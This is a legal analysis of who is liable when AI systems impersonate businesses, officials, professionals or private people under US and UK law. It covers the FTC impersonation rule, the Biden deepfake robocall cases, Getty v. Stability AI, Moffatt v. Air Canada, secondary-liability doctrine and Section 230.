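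Under the EU guidelines, agents should name the person or company behind them. If an American state applied that duty to bots used for political speech, it would raise the anonymity problem directly, because the Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Sellers have a much weaker claim to anonymity, since their customers need to know whom they are paying. A state could therefore limit the duty to commercial bots. A truthful answer about who runs the chatbot would help the customer in Case B more than one about whether it is human.

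## What do fraud and consumer rules forbid when AI poses as a company, an official or a professional?

In the United States, it is already illegal to lie about which company or agency a chatbot represents. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) took effect on April 1, 2024. It has no special provision for AI, so a chatbot's operator has the same duties as someone who sends emails or makes phone calls.

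### What the FTC has to prove

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* forbids posing as a government body or a business, or as someone who works for one. It also forbids false claims of affiliation, which for a business include claims of endorsement or sponsorship. The misrepresentation must be in or affecting commerce, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services. A "business" can be a nonprofit, and an "officer" can be any employee or agent, so the rule covers posing as a made-up call-center worker.

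The FTC doesn't have to prove that the impersonator meant to deceive anyone. The FTC's *Petition for Rulemaking of Central Office of Reform and Efficiency* records a request to add a knowledge requirement, but the rule still has none. However, the FTC Act allows civil penalties only if the defendant knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited the conduct. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in April 2025, when the FTC reviewed the rule's first year.

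Deceptive business practices were illegal long before 2024, so the rule mainly improves the remedies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting money back for victims. When someone breaks a formal rule, the FTC has another way to seek refunds, and it can also seek penalties. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, since the FTC Act doesn't let private people sue.

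The FTC said it had brought five cases in the first year and named four: two student-loan schemes, a debt collector that pursued invented debts, and a company selling online business opportunities. Superior Servicing allegedly took millions of dollars from student borrowers by pretending to be affiliated with the Department of Education. The FTC's summaries don't describe any of the four as AI cases.

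In the largest known result, a federal court entered a $106.8 million judgment in October 2026 against a debt-relief operation that had allegedly posed as banks, credit card companies and government agencies. According to Newsroom America's *Court Permanently Shuts Down Debt Relief Scheme That Impersonated Banks* (2026), the court also permanently banned the operators and ordered them to turn over their assets. The same day, the FTC (2026) announced a new suit over an alleged government impersonation scheme.

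### The fake bank chatbot

Case B, where a chatbot falsely claims to act for a bank, fits the rule well. The FTC would need a transcript of the claim, a statement from the bank that it had no connection with the chatbot, and some reason to think the lie affected customers' behavior. The last is easy to show, because few people would give their account details to a chatbot that didn't claim to represent anyone.

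The bank would also have to prove a valid trademark and likely confusion under the Lanham Act, though neither is hard when the chatbot uses its exact name. The FTC's advantage is larger when the chatbot hints at the connection without giving a name, for example by asking about "your account with us" on a page in the bank's colors. The rule covers posing as a business "by implication", so the agency could rely on the whole impression without identifying a protected mark.

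The remedies differ more than what each plaintiff must prove. The bank can get an injunction, and perhaps the operator's profits, but it can't sue to recover its customers' money. The FTC can seek refunds for those customers, but it chooses its own cases and may never learn of a chatbot that fooled forty people. If the FTC doesn't act, a customer would have to sue for fraud or under a state consumer-protection statute.

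If the chatbot asked for account details, the FTC could add a claim under section 521 of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which forbids using false statements to get customers' financial information. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, describes a debt-relief case in which the agency brought claims under both this section and the impersonation rule.

The case is harder when an honest company's chatbot invents a partnership with the bank without being told to. The company could still be in violation, because the rule doesn't require intent. Penalties would be difficult to justify for the first such answer, but much easier to justify if the company ignored complaints and left the chatbot running.

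### Two proposals that stalled

On March 1, 2024, the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to ban the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have covered anyone who supplies goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for illegal impersonation. Lawyers call this liability for the "means and instrumentalities" of fraud.

The law firm note *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking* reports that the agency illustrated an earlier version of the supplier proposal with the example of a person who makes and sells fake tax-agent badges. Unlike those badges, which have almost no honest use, a voice-cloning tool has many, but its maker knows that some customers will use it to steal. The dispute was largely over whether this general awareness amounts to "reason to know".

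Technology groups said the supplier proposal would force companies to police how customers use their products and would discourage useful tools. TechFreedom, a think tank, also asked whether Section 230 protects AI tools. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, argued that the FTC hadn't found any supplier that had itself passed on a false statement. These objections have some force against the "reason to know" standard. They are much weaker when a supplier actually knows what a particular customer is doing, and the FTC could have kept a narrower rule for that situation.

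In December, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it was dropping the supplier proposal "at this time". It scheduled a hearing on the individuals proposal for January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still listed only the rule's three original sections in June 2026, and there is no known adoption since then. Industry opposition doesn't explain the delay very well, because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a software trade association both supported covering individuals.

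In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the rule, or otherwise act, against online platforms' advertising systems that help impersonation scams reach people. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms profit from optimizing ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". The announcement proposed no specific changes, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026), so any new duty is probably a long way off.

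### The relatives and the person whose voice was copied

The proposal to cover impersonation of individuals would have helped most in Case C, the call in a cloned voice that asks relatives for money. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* says it was meant to cover "grandparent scams", in which the caller poses as a grandchild in trouble. The current rule doesn't apply to a caller who poses only as a relative. It might apply if a second voice on the call claimed to be a police officer. Even then, the FTC would have to connect the lie with goods or services, such as a bail bond.

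In 2024, the FTC took the view that section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits deceptive impersonation of individuals. If that is right, the proposal would have made it easier to get money from callers without changing what they may legally do.

The relatives have a straightforward fraud claim. They must show that the caller knowingly told them something false and meant them to act on it, and that they lost money because they reasonably believed it. The quality of the voice clone matters only to whether their belief was reasonable, which a frightened parent should have little trouble showing. The claim would be the same if the caller had imitated the voice without AI.

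The person whose voice the caller copied can't bring that fraud claim because he wasn't deceived and didn't pay anything. Fraud law treats him as a witness, even though he may have suffered badly if his parents lost their savings or no longer trust his calls.

Criminal law takes more account of the son. US prosecutors would probably charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to get money by deception over a phone line. They could also consider the federal identity-theft statutes, which protect a person's "means of identification", including names and biometric data such as a voice print. Lawyers could dispute whether a cloned voice counts as a voice print, but a caller who gives the son's name has used a means of identification anyway.

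Existing laws in Britain and India already cover such calls. Section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or cause a loss, even if nobody believes it, so a caller has still committed the offense if the parent hangs up. India punishes cheating by personation under its criminal code, and under section 66D of the Information Technology Act when the offender uses a computer or communication device. The criminal code offense applies whether the person imitated is real or imaginary, so it would also cover a synthetic caller with an invented name.

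### The robocall in President Biden's voice

The fullest test of these laws so far began on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters got a call that sounded like President Biden and told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. He admitted organizing the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI.

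The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, responded on February 8 by ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That statute requires consent for most automated calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which bans sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm, though the fine is often linked with the ruling. The calls had displayed the number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat. The fine came to about $600 for each of the nearly 10,000 calls.

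Kramer's message was also a recording, so it needed consent whether or not a computer had made the voice. The FCC's ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because a caller might otherwise argue that their voices are neither artificial nor prerecorded. Courts don't have to follow the ruling, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges may interpret the statute for themselves. Most would probably agree with the FCC, because "artificial" naturally describes a synthetic voice.

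New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, as the national Democratic Party hadn't approved its date. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether this argument persuaded them.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and three companies involved in sending the calls. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal didn't prevent the lawsuit, because the civil claims were based on different statutes and had a lower standard of proof. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the allegations against him as true.

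The three voters each realized that the caller wasn't Biden and voted in the primary, so a fraud claim would have failed. But the telephone statute allows $500 for an unlawful call, and two state election laws allow $1,000 each, all without proof that anyone believed the message. The court tripled the resulting $2,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Center Square reports that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation.

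| Action | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million penalty, September 2024 | He refused to pay; no collection known |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls | Settlement, August 2024 | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
| State prosecution of Kramer | Acquittal, June 2025 | None |
| Civil suit against Kramer | Judgment and nationwide injunction, November 2025 | $22,500 awarded; he said he wouldn't pay |
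| Civil suit against the three companies | Settled in 2025 | No payment known |

A League official was too generous in calling the judgment a "critical precedent" (Insurance Journal, 2025), because nobody argued Kramer's side and the court assumed without deciding that private people can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on. The injunction may prove more useful than the precedent. It bars Kramer from running another deceptive and coercive robocall campaign against voters, and a judge could punish a breach as contempt of court.

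Kramer's refusal to pay the FCC has not been unlawful so far. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's system of fines because its orders don't bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the money isn't due unless the Justice Department sues within five years and wins a new trial, with a jury if the defendant wants one. The FCC's findings don't count in that trial, and the fine collects no interest in the meantime. The deadline for suing Kramer is the end of September 2029. He already owes the $22,500, because that is a court judgment.

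Before the 2026 midterms, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for an exception to the consent rule that would allow political calls to cellphones in AI voices, up to three in 30 days. Writing for a consumer group, Rouzer objected in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that the limit would mean little because so many campaigns and committees could each make three calls. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Even if the FCC had granted it, the ban on deceptive caller ID would still have applied to calls like Kramer's.

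### Chatbots that claim a license

A chatbot that says "I'm a licensed therapist" might not be impersonating any particular person or business. Publicity law doesn't apply if the chatbot uses nobody's name, and the FTC's rule doesn't apply if the chatbot claims no connection with a clinic or an agency. States have long prohibited people from making the same false claim by reserving professional titles for license holders.

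California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, extends those title laws to AI in health care. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys a system that uses protected terms, letters or phrases to suggest that it has a health care license. The ban covers advertising and the system's behavior in use, so a company can be liable for a chatbot's answers even if its marketing doesn't suggest a license. The system also may not imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and state professional licensing boards enforce the law.

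A board doesn't have to show that a patient believed the claim or came to harm. This is a large advantage over fraud law, because people who get poor advice from a false therapist may never discover it. But the law regulates only the claim to be licensed, so a chatbot can discuss someone's depression for months as long as it doesn't suggest that it has a license. Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

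Role-play is harder to judge. If a user asks a general chatbot to play a psychiatrist in a story and it claims a medical degree, the user knows the claim is fiction, so punishing the developer would protect nobody. The same claim is dangerous if another user finds a ready-made "psychiatrist" character in an app's catalogue and sincerely asks whether it is qualified. AB 489 doesn't clearly distinguish these cases, and the boards will have to decide which to pursue.

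State attorneys general can also use general consumer-protection law. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots allegedly marketed as mental health tools. No outcome is known.

DoNotPay advertised its legal service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Customers knew they were buying software, so the case was about false claims of quality and the FTC didn't need the impersonation rule.

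### Finding the offender and collecting the money

Kramer was unusually easy to pursue because he lived in the United States, admitted what he had done and gave interviews about it. The civil judgment still took 22 months, and there is no sign that he has paid any of the money. The caller in Case C may be abroad, using a rented number and a payment account in someone else's name. The relatives have a strong fraud claim, but they cannot recover anything until somebody identifies the caller.

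By late October 2026, the FTC had won more than $80 million for consumers under the rule, according to Newsroom America. That is about 3% of the $2.95 billion that people reported losing to business and government impersonators in 2024 alone. The total is less than the $106.8 million judgment from the week before, so it presumably excludes that judgment or counts only part of it. A judgment against a fraudulent company often far exceeds what the company still owns.

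Some measures work even if no one finds the offender. Since 2024, the FTC has had 19 websites taken down for impersonating the agency. In the first year, it did this by writing to the companies that register web addresses. A bank could try the same approach against the chatbot in Case B. The operator can open another site the next day, but the agency needs to do little more than write a letter for each removal.

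Victims may have a better chance of getting money from a bank than from the caller. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. American law requires refunds for transfers that customers didn't authorize, but generally not for those they were tricked into making themselves. The relatives in Case C would therefore probably recover their savings in Britain but not in the United States.

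## Who is liable now: the user, the deployer, the platform or the developer?

A victim who can't find the impersonator, or finds one with no money, will look for another defendant, usually a company that supplied, ran or hosted the technology. Direct liability holds a company responsible for its own wrongful act, such as Lovo's alleged sale of cloned voices. Secondary liability covers helping or encouraging someone else's wrong, and the claimant usually has to prove what the company knew or intended. Generative AI blurs this distinction, because the user asks for the output but the company's model produces it.

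### The watermark nobody wanted

The fullest ruling on this problem is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided in the High Court in London in November 2025. Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. Early versions were trained on photographs with the watermarks of Getty Images and iStock, two brands of the same picture agency, and sometimes added garbled copies of those watermarks to new pictures. Getty sued for trademark infringement.

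Getty had to show that Stability itself used the marks in the course of trade. Smith explained in her judgment (The National Archives) that this requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the use. The EU's top court had applied the test leniently to intermediaries. It held that Google didn't use a mark when advertisers chose it as a search keyword, eBay didn't use the marks on goods its sellers listed, and Amazon didn't use a perfume's mark by storing bottles for an outside seller.

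Stability wanted the same treatment because the user writes the prompt. Its barrister told Smith that the user was completely in control of the model, but accepted that this was an overstatement when she questioned it. Professor Farid, an expert witness, explained that someone painting in Photoshop places every pixel, while someone using an image model makes a request, pushes a button and loses control of what comes out. No prompt will produce a dog if the developer never trained the model on pictures of dogs.

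Smith held Stability responsible because it had made the models available to the public and could have removed the watermarked photographs before training. From version 2 onwards, it had also chosen the training data. Stability also weakened its own case by arguing that no customer would want a watermark, which spoils the picture. Smith found it very hard to see how users could control something that none of them wanted and that appeared without their asking.

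Getty also had to show that people would take the watermark as a sign of a commercial connection. One user found iStock watermarks on well over half of the pictures from a single prompt. He wrote to ask Getty whether he could legally use the pictures and how Stable Diffusion licensed its material. Smith concluded that a significant proportion of users might assume that Getty had licensed its photographs for training.

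She found only narrow infringement. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty won over version 1 for the iStock marks and version 2.1 for the Getty Images marks. Getty lost over two later versions because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with them. Getty would not have had to prove confusion if it had shown an identical copy of its own name, but its clearest real-life example read "imaiges".

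In December 2025, the High Court of England and Wales refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings but let Getty appeal on copyright (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)). Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, but it isn't known to have obtained permission. Getty's appeal reached that court in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment is known as of early December. The appeal concerns whether the model itself is an infringing copy, so it shouldn't change who is responsible for a false brand.

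### What if the user asks for a false brand?

If a user asks an image model for a letter on a bank's official stationery and sends it to the bank's customers, Getty's best argument against Stability doesn't work, because this user wants the logo. Smith wrote that people's view of who is responsible for a picture may depend on whether they deliberately tried to generate it.

Some of her reasoning would still apply, because the developer trained the model on the logo and could block the request. Stability, for example, already scanned prompts on its own platform for celebrities' names. But a customer who receives the letter thinks it comes from the bank and has probably never heard of the developer. The logo is therefore hard to call the developer's own commercial message, and a court could well treat the developer like Google in the keyword case. The user would be liable for trademark infringement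 if the letter was part of a business, and for fraud either way.

The publishers' case against Cohere falls between these two situations. Cohere's users asked for an article from a named publisher, so they wanted the brand, but only on a real article. The falsehood came from the model, so the case is closer to Getty's watermark than to the forged letter, and it makes sense to treat Cohere as the one using the mark.

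The EU's top court may soon rule on a related copyright question. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. The court doesn't have to follow its adviser, and a copyright ruling wouldn't decide who counts as using a trademark.

### A company answers for its own chatbot

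The best-known case on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

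Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, and a loss that the customer suffered by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

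Rulings by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, but its reasoning here is conventional, and American and British judges would probably agree with it. A company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers because it chose to communicate with them that way. This holds even if an outside vendor built the chatbot, though the company may be able to recover its loss from the vendor.

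In Case B, where a chatbot falsely claims to act for a bank, the bank isn't normally responsible for what the chatbot says. A company can be bound by someone who merely appears to have authority, but only if the company's own conduct created that appearance, and an impostor's claim isn't enough. The bank might be responsible if it had left a link to the fake on its own help page after customers complained. The chatbot's operator is the deployer and can't blame the software, just as Air Canada couldn't.

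A more difficult case is an honest loan-comparison website whose chatbot falsely tells customers that the site is the bank's official partner. The website could be liable to its customers under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, and to the bank for trademark infringement. Neither the website nor the customer asked for the false claim, so it resembles the watermark in *Getty*. The bank could argue that the model's developer had the most control over the claim. The developer would answer that customers saw only the website's name, so any commercial message was the website's.

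### When is a supplier liable for its customer's infringement?

In US trademark law, secondary liability starts with *Inwood v. Ives* (1982). Ives sold a drug in colored capsules, and other companies sold generic versions in the same colors. Some pharmacists put Ives's brand name on bottles of the generic drug. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable for such infringement if it intentionally encourages it, or if it keeps supplying someone who it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Courts later extended this rule to services, provided the company directly controls and monitors the means of infringement.

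*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) shows how specific the knowledge has to be. Tiffany made test purchases on eBay and found that about three-quarters of the supposed Tiffany silver was fake. eBay removed the listings that Tiffany reported, usually within a day, but didn't ban sales of Tiffany jewelry. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for eBay on this claim because a company must know about particular infringing listings, or deliberately avoid finding out, rather than just know that there are many counterfeits.

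Suppose the bank in Case B finds that the operator runs its chatbot through an account with an AI company. Before the bank complains, the AI company is in much the same position as eBay. If the bank then sends the AI company the account name and transcripts of the false claims, and the company keeps the account open, the bank has a good case under *Inwood*.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court adopted a much narrower rule for copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a claimant can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Supreme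 Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*).

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but they disagreed about the rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She still sided with Cox because the record companies hadn't proved the necessary intent.

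If the same rule applied to trademarks, the AI company in the example could ignore the bank's complaint. It would be liable only if it had encouraged the impersonation or designed its service for it. These conditions are close to the tests for tools in Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues think *Cox* is likely to have significant implications for trademark law. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that trademark defendants will rely on *Cox*.

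Defendants who rely on *Cox* to defeat trademark claims should lose in the lower courts for now. *Cox* is about copyright, and *Inwood* expressly makes a company liable for continuing to supply a known trademark infringer. *Inwood* is a Supreme Court decision, so only that Court can overrule it. The defendants would have a better argument there. In a 1984 case about Sony's video recorders, the Court described *Inwood*'s standard as narrow compared with the copyright rule the film studios wanted. After *Cox*, copyright has the narrower standard, and the justices may not see why a trademark owner should find it easier than a record company to sue a supplier.

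Even a broad reading of *Cox* wouldn't protect a developer from a claim over its own acts. The publishers say that Cohere itself used their marks, so they don't need to prove that it helped anyone else infringe.

### What does a developer know about a general-purpose model?

The *Tiffany* rule suits a marketplace, where each listing has a seller and stays up long enough for someone to report it. A general-purpose model has no listings. Its developer knows that some customers will use it to impersonate people, but eBay had the same kind of general knowledge about counterfeits and wasn't liable.

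The singer in Case A might instead complain to the developer that the model imitates her voice whenever anybody types her name. That is more specific than a general warning about impersonation, but it probably isn't enough under *Inwood* because it doesn't identify an infringing customer. It would help her more in a direct claim, as evidence that the developer could prevent the imitation and chose not to.

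Developers often use software to look for abuse, which raises the question of whether a company knows about content that only its software has reviewed. Judge Richard Seeborg considered this in *Bouck v. Meta*, a California case about an investment fraud advertised on Facebook and Instagram. He thought that even a quick look at one advertisement would have made a reader suspicious. Meta replied that software, not a human, had reviewed it. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software.

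*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the judge for treating a difficult question superficially. The criticism is fair, because the judge didn't distinguish between ads that the software flagged as probable fraud and Meta ran anyway, and fraudulent ads that the software missed. It is easy to say that Meta knew about the fraud in the first case, but the second involves a poor filter, which sounds more like negligence.

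British law also requires more than general awareness of misuse. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords held that Amstrad wasn't liable for selling a twin-cassette recorder that many buyers would use to copy music illegally, because the buyers decided what to copy. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who helps with someone else's infringement must know the essential facts that make it wrongful. A developer of a general-purpose voice tool would rely on both decisions, but they wouldn't help much if the developer had joined in a customer's plan to imitate the singer.

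### Is a model's output somebody else's content?

In the United States, a company may have a further defense under Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". But anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the content counts as a provider of it. Section 230 therefore protects Facebook when a stranger posts a false statement, but the protection is much less certain when Facebook's own software writes part of the statement.

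Many lawyers think that a model's output is its developer's own content. An article in the Daily Journal argues that Section 230 can't apply if the false statement didn't exist in any form before the chatbot published it. The article adds that people also build sentences from words they have seen before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from liability for defamation. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated content, according to GZERO Media.

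The contrary view relies on cases that protect "neutral" tools, which treat lawful and unlawful material alike. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend Section 230 as far as they could. A Senate bill would have made clear that the statute doesn't protect AI companies from liability for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

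On March 24, 2026, Seeborg ruled differently in two cases involving similar frauds. In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used the fraudsters' message to generate new text and images for the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from those claims because, although the fraudsters had provided the inspiration, the new language was "still the creation of Meta".

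The claimants in *Suddeth v. Meta* said that fraudsters had used their likenesses in fake endorsements of investments. They challenged the software Meta used to distribute the advertisements, not any tool that had helped write them. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the fraudsters alone had decided to use the claimants' likenesses and invent the endorsements. On this reasoning, people whose likenesses appear in a fake advertisement have a much better chance against Meta if they can show that Meta's AI helped make it.

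In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck* because a federal statute bars this kind of state-law claim over false statements connected with buying securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false advertisements, but that argument brought their claims under the statute. Eric Goldman's blog reports that another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. None of these investors had proved that Meta's tool wrote anything.

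Other courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). No federal appeals court is known to have decided whether the statute covers a model's output.

In Case C, a caller uses a private person's cloned voice to ask relatives for money. The reasoning in *Bouck* fits these facts better than *Suddeth* does, because the relatives believed the script on the strength of a voice that the voice-cloning service's software generated. The service might try to rely on *Suddeth* because the caller wrote the script and uploaded the recording, and the service would convert any words into any voice. Even if the service lost its Section 230 defense, the relatives would still have to prove that it knew about the fraud or was negligent.

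### Why the same publicity claim can depend on the court

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so a platform can't use it as a defense to a trademark or false-endorsement claim under the Lanham Act. The platform may be able to use it against a false-advertising claim, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that the exception doesn't cover such a claim unless it involves a trademark or something similar. The exception doesn't cover fraud or negligence claims either.

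Courts disagree about whether Section 230 bars publicity claims. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine that owned its models' publicity rights sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites accused of using its pictures of the models. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. It worried that online services would otherwise have to comply with many different state laws. Publicity rights come from state law, so Section 230 barred the claim.

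The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. Two of the three judges held that the exception also covers state intellectual property laws, and that Pennsylvania's publicity right qualifies because it protects the commercial value of an identity, so Hepp could continue her claim against Facebook.

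The reading in *Hepp* is more natural, since the exception refers to "any law" and doesn't mention federal law. The reading in *CCBill* is more practical for platforms that operate in all fifty states. Until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves the split, the singer in Case A has a good reason to sue a platform in Philadelphia rather than Los Angeles, if the Philadelphia court has jurisdiction.

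New York's section 50 began as a privacy law, and in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a federal trial court there held that a section 50 claim isn't an intellectual property claim. The court therefore held that Section 230 protected the online retailers a model had sued. The statute's focus on identity helped the voice actors who sued Lovo, but it hurts claimants who sue a platform.

Britain has no equivalent of Section 230. Regulations from 2002 protect a host from damages over material its users supply, as long as it doesn't know the material is unlawful and removes it quickly once it does. A social network that only hosts the headphone advertisement can use this protection. An AI service would have more trouble relying on it, because its users supply the prompts but not the output.

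### What contracts can and can't do

AI companies' terms of service usually make the user responsible for the output. Stability's terms for its own image service made users "solely responsible" for what they generated. The model card for version 2, which describes the model's proper uses, listed impersonating people without their consent as misuse. Smith held that users' acceptance of such terms couldn't show that Stability lacked control over the watermarks.

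A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If the headphone company accepts terms that make it responsible for every imitation, the singer can still sue the voice-cloning service. The terms matter afterwards, when the company and the service argue over who should pay.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. Suppose the singer wins $400,000 from the headphone company, which has an indemnity from its advertising agency. The company can recover the money from the agency, if the agency can afford it. The singer can collect the full award from the company whether or not the agency pays. Some AI companies offer business customers similar promises, but these often exclude deliberate infringement and so wouldn't help an advertiser who set out to copy her.

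A ban on impersonation in a platform's terms doesn't necessarily help the victims. The investors in *Bouck* argued that Meta had broken its contract with them because its terms prohibited fraudulent advertisements. Judge Seeborg rejected this argument because the terms set rules for users, and Meta hadn't promised to stop anyone from breaking them.

### Models that the developer can't take back

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions in Getty's case, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it.

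Smith accepted that Stability had less control over downloaded models, because users can change the code and train the model further. She still held it responsible for the watermarks that downloaded copies of version 2 produced, since it had trained the model and written the code. A developer therefore can't avoid direct liability in Britain simply by letting users run the model themselves. But if someone else trains a downloaded model on the singer's recordings, that person has added the ability to imitate her and is the more obvious defendant.

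Secondary liability is harder to apply. *Inwood* covers a company that continues to supply a known infringer, but a developer that has published its weights may supply nothing further. If the bank in Case B complains a year after the operator downloaded the model, the developer has no account to close. The developer of a hosted model could be liable for ignoring the same complaint. The present rule therefore favors the kind of release that makes abuse hardest to stop. A developer that encouraged impersonation when it published the model could still be liable.

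### Who would answer in the three cases?

Suppose in Case A the headphone company uploads the singer's recordings to a general voice-cloning service and runs the advertisement on a social network. In Case B the fraudster instructs the chatbot and runs it on someone else's platform. In Case C the caller uploads a voicemail to a cloning service and then makes the call over an ordinary phone network. In each case a separate developer supplies the model, and none of the suppliers encourages impersonation or has received a complaint. "Settled" means an established rule clearly covers the facts, and "open" means courts disagree or haven't decided.

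| Case and law | User | Deployer | Platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, United States | Liable under publicity law and the Lanham Act. Settled | Probably not liable under *Inwood* before it knows of the infringement. Publicity claim: open | Not liable under *Inwood* without specific knowledge: settled. Publicity claim: open, because of *Hepp* and *CCBill* | Probably not liable for a clone the user requested. Open |
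| A, United Kingdom | Probably liable in passing off. Open whether a voice alone is enough | Not liable as an accessory without knowledge: settled. Direct liability: open | No damages as a host before it knows. Settled | Open whether *Getty* extends to an imitation the user requested |
| B, United States | Same person as the deployer | Liable to the customer for fraud and to the bank under the Lanham Act. Settled | Section 230 bars most fraud claims: settled. Open if the platform's own AI helped write the lie | Not liable under *Inwood* without specific knowledge: settled. Direct liability and Section 230: open |
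| B, United Kingdom | Same person as the deployer | Liable for fraud, passing off and trademark infringement. Settled | No damages as a host before it knows. Settled | Not liable as an accessory without knowledge: settled. Direct liability: open |
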